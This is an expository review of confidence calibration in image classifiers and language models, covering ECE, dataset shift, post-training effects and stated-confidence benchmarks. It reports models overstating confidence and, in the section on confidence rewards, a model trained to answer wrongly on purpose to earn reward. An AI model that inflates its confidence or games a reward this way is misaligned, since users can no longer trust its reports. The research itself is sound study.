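With more than two labels, the straight line in log-odds is only an approximation, because the correction also depends on how the network scores the labels it didn't choose. Suppose a network with 100 labels gives its answer a score of 90%. If one other label has the remaining 10%, a temperature of 2 lowers the score to 75%. If the 10% is spread evenly over the other 99 labels, the same temperature lowers the score to 23%. A user who sees only "90%" can't tell these cases apart, and the calibration curve at 90% is an average over all the cases that occur.

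### What rounding destroys

Much of the information in an overconfident network's scores is in the last few points of the scale, and rounding to the nearest ten removes it. A display that rounds this way shows every score of 95 or more as 100, but at a temperature of 2, the accuracy of those answers ranges from 81% to 100%. Rounding loses little information lower on the scale, where a displayed 60 covers scores from 55 to 65 and accuracies from about 53% to 58%.

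Suppose the network gives the scores 96, 99 and 99.9 to equal numbers of answers, and about 17%, 9% and 3% of those answers, respectively, are wrong. A user who can tolerate 5% errors could accept the answers at 99.9 and check the rest. After rounding, all three groups have a score of 100 and an average error rate of almost 10%, so the user has to accept all of the answers or none. The user can't tell the groups apart by the rounded score, however many answers they check.

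Rounding to whole percentages is better, but a displayed 100% still covers accuracies from 93% up. Showing odds would keep more information, because stated error chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are easy to tell apart on a screen. For this network, they correspond to actual error rates of about 1 in 4, 1 in 11 and 1 in 33.

Reliability diagrams have the same weakness when they use bins of equal width. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins to compute ECE, so the top one starts at a score of 93.3. At a temperature of 2, that bin would combine accuracies from 79% to 100%. *MLHNet-Lung*, a 2026 paper on a classifier for CT scans of the lungs, used even wider bins. Most of its test images fell in the bin from 0.80 to 1.00, where the average score was 0.964 and the accuracy was 0.973. These are close, but the bin reduces the curve for most of the classifier's answers to a single point, so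 a user couldn't learn from it whether an answer at 0.82 deserves less trust than one at 0.99.

### Newer image classifiers

Overconfidence didn't keep growing as networks became more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, even without temperature scaling. The Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer were among the best. Neither relies on convolutions, the sliding filters that LeNet and ResNet use.

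Within most families, larger networks were still slightly worse calibrated. Pretraining, which is training on a large general collection before training on the task itself, had no consistent effect on calibration. One ResNet-type network had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether its pretraining collection held 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues therefore suggested that a network's architecture largely determines how well calibrated it is. They also found that the more accurate ResNet-type networks looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins, so small differences in ECE should be interpreted with care.

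Later measurements suggest that architecture is less decisive. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, image models from 2022 and 2023, and found that all three were underconfident on ImageNet. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) trained a small ConvNeXt without pretraining to sort images into 25 broad categories. That model was overconfident, with an average score of 95.4% and an accuracy of 91.3%. A Vision Transformer trained in the same way had an ECE of 0.084, against 0.025 for a ResNet, which reverses the order that Minderer and colleagues found.

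These experiments differ in task and network size, so they don't isolate a cause. *Beyond Overconfidence* lists architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes but doesn't separate their effects. A user who has learned to discount a ResNet's scores would be wrong to do the same with a ConvNeXt whose accuracy is higher than its scores, and couldn't tell from the scores alone that the two networks differ in this way.

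### What happens when the data change

A calibration curve describes a system on a particular kind of data. Su and colleagues changed the data in a way people might not notice. Their networks learned the 25 broad categories from 383 subtypes, such as particular breeds or objects, then sorted images of 3,872 other subtypes into the same categories. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, while its average score fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217.

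That ECE almost exactly equals the average score minus the accuracy, which is possible only if accuracy is below the score in nearly every bin. The whole curve must therefore have dropped below the diagonal. Discrimination also worsened, with the AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18 across the datasets with large drops in accuracy, which suggests that the curve became flatter too. A user who read this network's scores as its accuracy would have been about right on familiar subtypes but would have overestimated its accuracy by more than 20 points on new ones.

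The effect was smaller on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that covers its categories much more densely. The five networks' accuracy there fell by 7 to 13 points on new species, while their average scores fell by 2 to 4. Su and colleagues trained all these networks from scratch. In a separate check, pretraining reduced the overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded familiar images until the ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on new subtypes. Its average confidence fell by 17.3 points on the degraded images, compared with 9.9 on the new subtypes. A user can expect some drop in confidence when a photograph is blurry, but much less when a clear photograph shows something new.

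Changed data can also make calibration look better. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, the ECE of the newer models fell as the images became harder, even though the models made more mistakes. They had started out underconfident, and harder images raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly canceled the underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence in advance then raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool a ResNet.

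Hospitals face this problem whenever they use a classifier trained on another hospital's patients. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on another's. At the original site, the networks were underconfident and needed temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82, though this estimate used only 202 images. At the new site, one network's ECE was 0.022 for a collapsed lung and 0.181 for fluid around the lungs. A doctor would have to learn a separate curve for each condition, even with the same network and patients.

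Applying the temperatures from the original site hardly changed the ECE at the new one. It also raised the networks' average confidence in their wrong predictions in all four combinations of network and condition, in one case from 0.72 to 0.76. This rise was inevitable, because a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a safety problem, but the lack of a consistent improvement in ECE to offset it is stronger evidence against the correction.

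A classifier for heart recordings shows a similar decline in calibration. In *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* (2026), the average ECE across diagnoses rose from 0.124 on the original data to 0.210 on recordings from another source. The errors were largest for the two diagnoses rarest in the new data, for which only 18% and 14% of the flagged cases were correct. The system's ranking of patients remained more reliable than its probabilities, so its scores could still help decide whose recording to review first.

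Developers can prepare for such changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated on both the original and the changed data. Fitting the temperature on ordinary examples mixed with about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures also made single models better calibrated on changed data, but often made them worse calibrated on the original data. This correction could therefore produce a worse curve at a hospital much like the one that supplied the original data.

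The calibration method that works best in one setting may not work best in another. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on each of eight models that combine images and text, then ranked the methods again on medical images from outside sources. For retinal images, the correlation between the two rankings was near or below zero for most models. A user can therefore infer little from a good result in the developer's own tests about which curve to expect elsewhere.

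### S-shaped curves

Zhang and colleagues' networks estimate the probability that a disease is present, so a score near 0 is a confident "no". The calibration curve for such scores plots the share of positive cases against the score, and it can bend at both ends.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found S-shaped curves for boosted decision trees on seven of their eight problems. Fewer cases were positive than predicted at low scores, and more were at high scores. Boosting builds a long series of simple models, each trained with more weight on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012) tracked the scores over 1,024 steps and saw them move away from 0 and 1 toward the middle. One explanation, from Schapire and colleagues (1998), is that boosting makes the vote less one-sided on easy cases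 in order to do better on hard ones, so even easy cases get middling scores.

Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, had a milder S-shaped curve on some problems for a different reason. An average can be 0 only if every tree predicts 0, so any disagreement among the trees pulls the average toward the middle.

Naive Bayes, a method that treats every piece of evidence as independent, had the reverse shape, steep at both ends and shallow in the middle. Suppose two measurements are copies of each other, and each favors a disease by 3 to 1 in a group where half the people have it. Naive Bayes multiplies the two and gets 9 to 1, a score of 90%, but the true probability is 75%. Counting all the evidence twice doubles the log-odds, which produces the same curve as a network that needs a temperature of 2.

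Peter Flach notes in a tutorial on classifier calibration that an S-shaped curve is a common sign of underconfidence. If a system reports its confidence in its answer instead of the probability of disease, a score of 0.1 becomes 90% confidence in "no disease", and the scale starts at 50%. A symmetrical S then folds into its upper half, which rises quickly and levels off. Both curves always rise, but the S was the hardest rising relation to learn in Byun's experiment, so users might learn the same classifier's curve a little faster if they saw its confidence in each answer.

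## How does post-training change a language model's curve?

Post-training usually pushes a language model's token probabilities toward certainty, while its accuracy rises only a little. Answers that would score 60, 75 and 90 in the base model can all score near 100 after post-training, although they still differ in how often they are right. Much of the calibration curve then lies within the last point or two of the scale.

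*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, especially when the prompt included examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted that model's calibration curve before and after post-training. Post-training moved the curve away from the diagonal, which the base model had followed closely.

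Users can rarely look up such a plot for a newer model. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They call their review an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

### Six models before and after

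*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and the confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its answer's letter. Each post-trained model answered the questions twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once in the chat format, which marks the text as a user's message and an assistant's reply. The table gives the ECE in each case, and its last column gives the share of answers that were wrong in the chat format.

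| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The chat format added 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE. Post-training therefore caused most of the increase in ECE, although for Llama 3.1 8B the chat format raised ECE about as much as post-training did.

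The last column helps show how the curves changed. A model that gave every answer a score of 100% would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. Gemma 3 4B comes very close to this, so its curve has shrunk to roughly a single point, at a score of 100% and an accuracy of 58%. The other Gemma model and the two Qwen models come fairly close. The Llama models' ECEs are only about half their shares of wrong answers, so many of their scores must still be well below 100%.

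This comparison assumes the ECEs cover only the answers the models chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe using the probabilities of all four options, but in that case a model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of only 0.21, half of what they report for Gemma 3 4B.

They also asked the models for their confidence directly. Each model assessed the four options one at a time, and its score was the probability of the word "true", a percentage it chose, or one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high". For the probability of "true", the average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the post-trained models in the chat format. It rose from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages and from 0.34 to 0.50 for labels. The base models were therefore already poorly calibrated when they stated their confidence as a percentage or label, so their reputation for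 good calibration applies mainly to their token probabilities.

### Answers presented as the model's own

A post-trained model is more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answers in either the assistant's reply or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that they were correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's reply, by 16 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points by percentages and 27 points by labels. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model they tested, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points.

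The higher confidence applied to both right and wrong answers. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's reply, depending on how the model expressed its confidence, and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message.

Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the prompts for percentages and labels asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The experiment also can't show whether post-training created this bias, because it didn't include the same comparison for base models. A developer can still improve calibration without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a score. For labels, this cut the average ECE from 0.50 to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34.

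### Why a reward for correct answers produces certainty

Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a large group. Each question has two answers, A and B, and A is right for 60% of the questions. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A.

A base model learns by predicting text, with the same logarithmic loss as a classifier. If the text gives the right answer each time, the average loss is

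$$L(q) = -0.6\,\ln q - 0.4\,\ln(1-q)$$

Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%. If a model gives A a probability of q and B the rest, its average log loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67. At q = 0.99 it is 1.85, because the loss is large in the 40% of cases in which B is right. Prediction training therefore leads to a score of 60% for an answer that is right 60% of the time, which is a point on the diagonal.

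In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is

$$R(q) = 0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

This expected reward increases until q reaches 1. A model that samples A 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, and one that always chooses A earns 0.60. The best policy under this reward therefore gives A a probability of 1, although A is right only 60% of the time. Its point on the plot moves from a score of 60 to 100 but stays at the same height. The same happens to any answer that is right more than half the time, so answers that are right 55% and 95% of the time both end up at 100.

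Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can stop the scores short of 100. The objective in Tomihari (2026), *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, for example, subtracts λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If the starting model is calibrated and A is right with probability p, the best value of q then satisfies

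$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.1, an answer that is right 55% of the time gets a score of 77. The score is 92 for an answer that is right 60% of the time, 99.8 at 75%, and 99.996 at 90%. The curve still rises throughout, but most of the rise is in the top tenth of the score scale, and much of it is in the top fifth of a percentage point. Its shape resembles that of an overconfident classifier with a temperature of about 5 or 6. A user could in principle learn it, but only if scores were displayed to several decimal places. With λ = 0.001, even an answer that is right 55% of the time would get a score of 100 to dozens of decimal places.

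*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes essentially the same argument for the common reinforcement learning methods. It extends the argument to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The loss keeps falling as this ratio grows, so nothing in the method keeps the probability at a level that matches the accuracy. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone also encourages guessing, because a wrong guess carries no penalty.

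Tomihari proposes another cause, which is that an update made in one context also affects others. The model's internal representations of different texts point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another (1 would mean the same direction). An update that makes a sampled word more probable in one context therefore tends to make it more probable in others. Since the model mostly samples words that already have a high probability, rewarding those samples makes the same words even more probable. This would raise confidence even if the reward didn't encourage it.

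### Rewards for sounding confident

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can affect the confidence a model states as well as its token probabilities. The reward in RLHF comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that such reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not those responses are correct.

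Suppose the reward model scores a response slightly higher when it ends with "I am 95% sure" than when it ends with "I am 60% sure", by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong. The language model then gets the highest reward by always writing 95%. This would move the points of the stated-confidence curve to the right in the same way, but for a different reason.

### Supervised training, GRPO and DPO compared

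Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same material from seven sets of questions, using a different method for each. One copy had supervised fine-tuning, which is further prediction training on example answers. Another had DPO, and the third had GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favors those that score above the group's average.

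For multiple-choice questions, the confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. For open questions, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and the score was the probability it assigned to "yes" as opposed to "no".

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
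| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this experiment shows how well each method repairs an overconfident model more than how a base model becomes overconfident. The abstract states that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the scores. However, both methods slightly lowered the ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, because it narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when the scores stay near 100. The only real loss of reliability was the drop in AUROC after DPO.

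The curves show detail that these averages leave out. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to each set of questions by score and divided them into ten equal groups. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, nine of the starting model's ten groups had average scores that rounded to 1.000. Yet accuracy rose steadily across those nine groups, from 65% in the lowest to 99.7% in the highest. The scores still ranked the answers usefully, but the differences between them were too small to see after rounding.

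The curve had a different shape on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. The table shows the average score in some of the ten groups and the percentage of answers in each that were right.

| Group | Before | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 → 17 | 12 → 5 | 0 → 14 |
| Fourth | 98 → 34 | 31 → 23 | 0 → 30 |
| Fifth | 100 → 45 | 46 → 44 | 1 → 44 |
| Sixth | 100 → 59 | 64 → 64 | 96 → 67 |
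| Eighth | 100 → 82 | 86 → 91 | 100 → 89 |
| Highest | 100 → 94 | 94 → 98 | 100 → 96 |

After GRPO, almost every score was close to either 0 or 100. The lower half of the answers had scores near 0 but were right 24% of the time, so the model was underconfident there. The upper half had scores near 100 and were right 85% of the time. The scores jumped from near 0 to near 100 where accuracy passed 50%. This is expected, because GRPO also rewarded the model for judging its own answers correctly, and the best policy for that is to say "yes" whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, and "no" otherwise. Before this training, the jump came much too early, at an accuracy of around 30%.

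Post-training can therefore change the curve in more than one way. With GRPO, the answers mostly stayed in order, but their scores crowded together at the ends of the scale. DPO had the same effect and also flattened part of the curve. Neither change was a simple shift, which would leave the scores spread out and lower the accuracy at each of them by a similar amount, so that a user could correct for it with a fixed discount. After DPO, accuracy in the four highest groups on TriviaQA was 88, 87, 90 and 88%, so showing the scores to more decimal places wouldn't have helped a user choose among them. But for TriviaQA's questions, Xie and colleagues used an empty response as the worse one in each pair, so DPO may behave differently with the pairs developers normally use.

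A curve with only two points might be easy to learn. Naylor and Domine found that people tend to learn a relation fastest when the cue values form two separate clusters. After GRPO, a user would need to learn only that answers scored near 0 are probably wrong and those scored near 100 are probably right. But when all the scores are near 100, as they are for most of the multiple-choice questions, a user can learn only the system's overall accuracy from experience.

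When scores are crowded together, users also lose control over how cautious to be. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the score for an answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. Similarly, a person using the starting model who decided to check every answer scored below 90, instead of below 50, would check hardly any more answers.

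Supervised training doesn't always improve calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, using versions its developers published from each stage of post-training. The paper calculated ECE separately from the average token probability of each answer and from the model's stated confidence.

| Stage completed | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
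|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.212 | 0.205 |

The token probabilities were already poorly calibrated after supervised training. This is consistent with the argument that prediction training produces calibration, which applies only to data like the training data. Xie and colleagues trained on questions from the same seven sets they tested on, and for the open questions they trained the model to judge its own answers, including wrong ones. Ordinary supervised training, by contrast, covers many kinds of request and may teach the model to answer questions whose answers it doesn't know.

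The stated confidence, by contrast, became better calibrated at each stage. The same training can therefore worsen one of a model's calibration curves while improving another, and experience with one kind of score may not help a user interpret the other.

### Rewarding honest confidence

When a model is rewarded only for correctness, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model states 10% or 99% confidence, so training does nothing to correct an overconfident number. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with others that depend on the stated confidence.

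One of these builds on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model states a confidence of c, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model therefore gets the highest reward by honestly setting c to p. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by answering as well as it can.

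Without the 1 for a correct answer, the reward no longer favours correct answers over wrong ones. The average reward becomes −(c − p)² − p(1 − p), which has a maximum of zero. A model can reach that maximum by always answering correctly with a confidence of 1, but always answering wrongly with a confidence of 0 is much easier and earns the same reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions, including easy mathematics problems that it got 95% right when trained with the correctness-only reward.

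Doubling the weight of the Brier score gives the model an incentive to answer some questions wrongly on purpose. If its confidence p is honest, its expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns a reward of 0, so the model does better to give one whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. On a set of questions about documents, some of which were missing, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. On harder mathematics problems, it fell to almost zero. Such a model might have a good calibration curve, but only because it no longer tries to answer the questions that make calibration difficult.

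With the properly balanced reward, the curve for one set of mathematics problems ran close to the diagonal, while the correctness-only reward left the model clearly overconfident. Accuracy was slightly lower with the balanced reward, at 31% instead of 32% on the hardest problems. Tan, Lin and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence. These mostly shifted the errors in the intended direction, so a developer can partly choose whether the remaining errors lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

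Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. The example with answers A and B shows this conflict for token probabilities, since the highest accuracy requires q = 1 and calibration requires q = 0.6. Stated confidence can avoid the conflict, because a model can choose A every time and still write "60%". Ma and colleagues also separate the two goals in training, and report that their method had the best calibration of those they compared, with accuracy about equal to that of ordinary GRPO.

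A good reward may still fail if the model's confidence scores start out clustered in a narrow range. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model sometimes writes, so a model that nearly always writes 95% has little chance of learning that 60% would get a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem and adds a supervised step before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a wider range of numbers. This improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

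### How far a repair carries over

Post-training seems to leave much of the information needed for calibration inside the model. In *BaseCal*, a linear conversion of OLMo 2's internal activity into that of its base model cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.212 to 0.031. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found directions in base models' internal activity that correspond to confidence. Adding these directions to the activity of the post-trained versions could raise or lower their stated confidence. Post-trained models may therefore be overconfident partly because they fail to use this information when they produce a score.

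Recovering the base model's scores helps only where the base model is well calibrated. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, OLMo 2 still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27 after the conversion. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that temperature scaling is also limited, because a temperature chosen for one subject often fails in another. They propose instead training the model toward less concentrated probabilities.

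Training a model to predict its own accuracy also has mixed results on unfamiliar questions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. They call this probability the model's accuracy on the question. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

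Before training, the models' stated predictions had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, but Yax and colleagues read these later predictions from the models' internal activity, so training may not account for the whole improvement.

They then compared the trained scores with the consistency of the model's answers, which is high when nearly all the probability is on one option, right or wrong. For M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M,

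$$\text{consistency} = 1 + \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

A model that gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01. If its confidence score reflects consistency, the model will look reliable on questions like this.

After training on some medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B gave scores on new medical topics that correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely the score matched consistency rather than accuracy.

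For the medical questions, a plot of the trained score against accuracy is U-shaped, because the model gave high scores both to questions it reliably got right and to many it reliably got wrong. The calibration curve can still rise throughout, because it averages all the answers with the same score. The consistent errors lower its upper end. A user who learned to trust high scores on familiar topics would trust them too much on new ones, and couldn't tell from the score that it had become less reliable.

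## What do language models say when asked how confident they are?

Most language models give a round number near the top of the scale, and it is often about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. A few recent models use the whole scale and have calibration curves close to the diagonal, at least on some sets of questions.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five earlier models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models mostly gave confidence scores between 80 and 100%, typically in multiples of five. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their accuracy at each score was far below the score. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating people, who also tend to express confidence in round numbers.

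They also tried prompts meant to reduce the overconfidence. With one, the model gave several guesses and a probability for each. With another, it judged its answer in a separate chat. Suitable prompts cut the ECE considerably, but the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Both results would be expected if the prompts mainly lowered all the scores together.

### A narrow band near the top

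Models can crowd their answers onto very few confidence scores. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight scores for the whole set (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and gave more than half of its answers a 95. On three other classification tasks it used 11 or 12 different scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores were similarly concentrated, and turning reasoning on or off didn't change this for either model.

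With so few scores, users have little choice about how cautious to be, as with crowded token probabilities. On the film reviews, setting aside the lowest-scoring 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available cutoff raised accuracy to 98.7% but meant setting aside 39.7%. Someone who needed 98% accuracy had to set aside about another sixth of the answers because the first cutoff fell 0.1 percentage points short.

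A developer with access to token probabilities can recover finer scores. When a model writes "95", its output layer has also given some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10\,d\,P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

If the tens digit has a 0.7 probability of being 9 and a 0.3 probability of being 8, and the units digit is certain to be 5, the score becomes 92 instead of 95. Weighting the digits this way gave 630 different scores on the film reviews, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the answers. But averaged over the four tasks, the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE hardly changed. Rounding therefore hid only a little information about which answers were right.

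*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that small post-trained models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. Gemma 3 4B did so on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but answered 57.2% correctly. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

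Size alone doesn't fix this. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, the much larger Gemma 4 31B, running without reasoning, gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time on MMLU-Pro. This is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and all four models in that test got fewer than half of the questions right. Gemma's curve is effectively a single point at the right edge of the plot, less than halfway up.

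Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 16 to 29% of questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma 3 4B had the largest gap, with an accuracy of 16% and an average stated confidence of about 94%.

### Near the diagonal, and almost flat

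*Confidence Bench*, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, shows how much newer models differ from one another. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, divided equally among four categories:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over
- calculations in which a small rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer
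- recall of a particular word, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- "unknowable" facts, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

The researchers asked each of 15 models every question three times. They requested an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and explained in the prompt that 25 means a random guess. If a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, they picked an answer at random and recorded a confidence of 25. One human volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and one minute per question.

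The main measure was the average Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random while always stating 25% confidence would give 0.1875. The table shows eight of the models and the volunteer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
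| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6's confidence scores were widely spread, and its accuracy rose with them. Its curve stayed close to the diagonal, and it was slightly underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores clustered near 25 and between 80 and 100, but its curve was almost flat, so answers in the upper cluster were hardly more likely to be right than answers in the lower one.

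A model that gave every answer the same confidence score, equal to its overall accuracy a, would have a Brier score of a(1 − a). For Opus 4.6 that would be 0.182, so its actual confidence scores are much more informative than a single number. For Flash-Lite it would be 0.247, well below the 0.367 it got, so a user who knew its overall accuracy would do better to rely on that than on its confidence scores.

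Newer models did not always have better Brier scores. Claude Opus improved from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6, but Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. Within each generation, the larger model had the lower, and so better, score. GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than with low effort (0.141).

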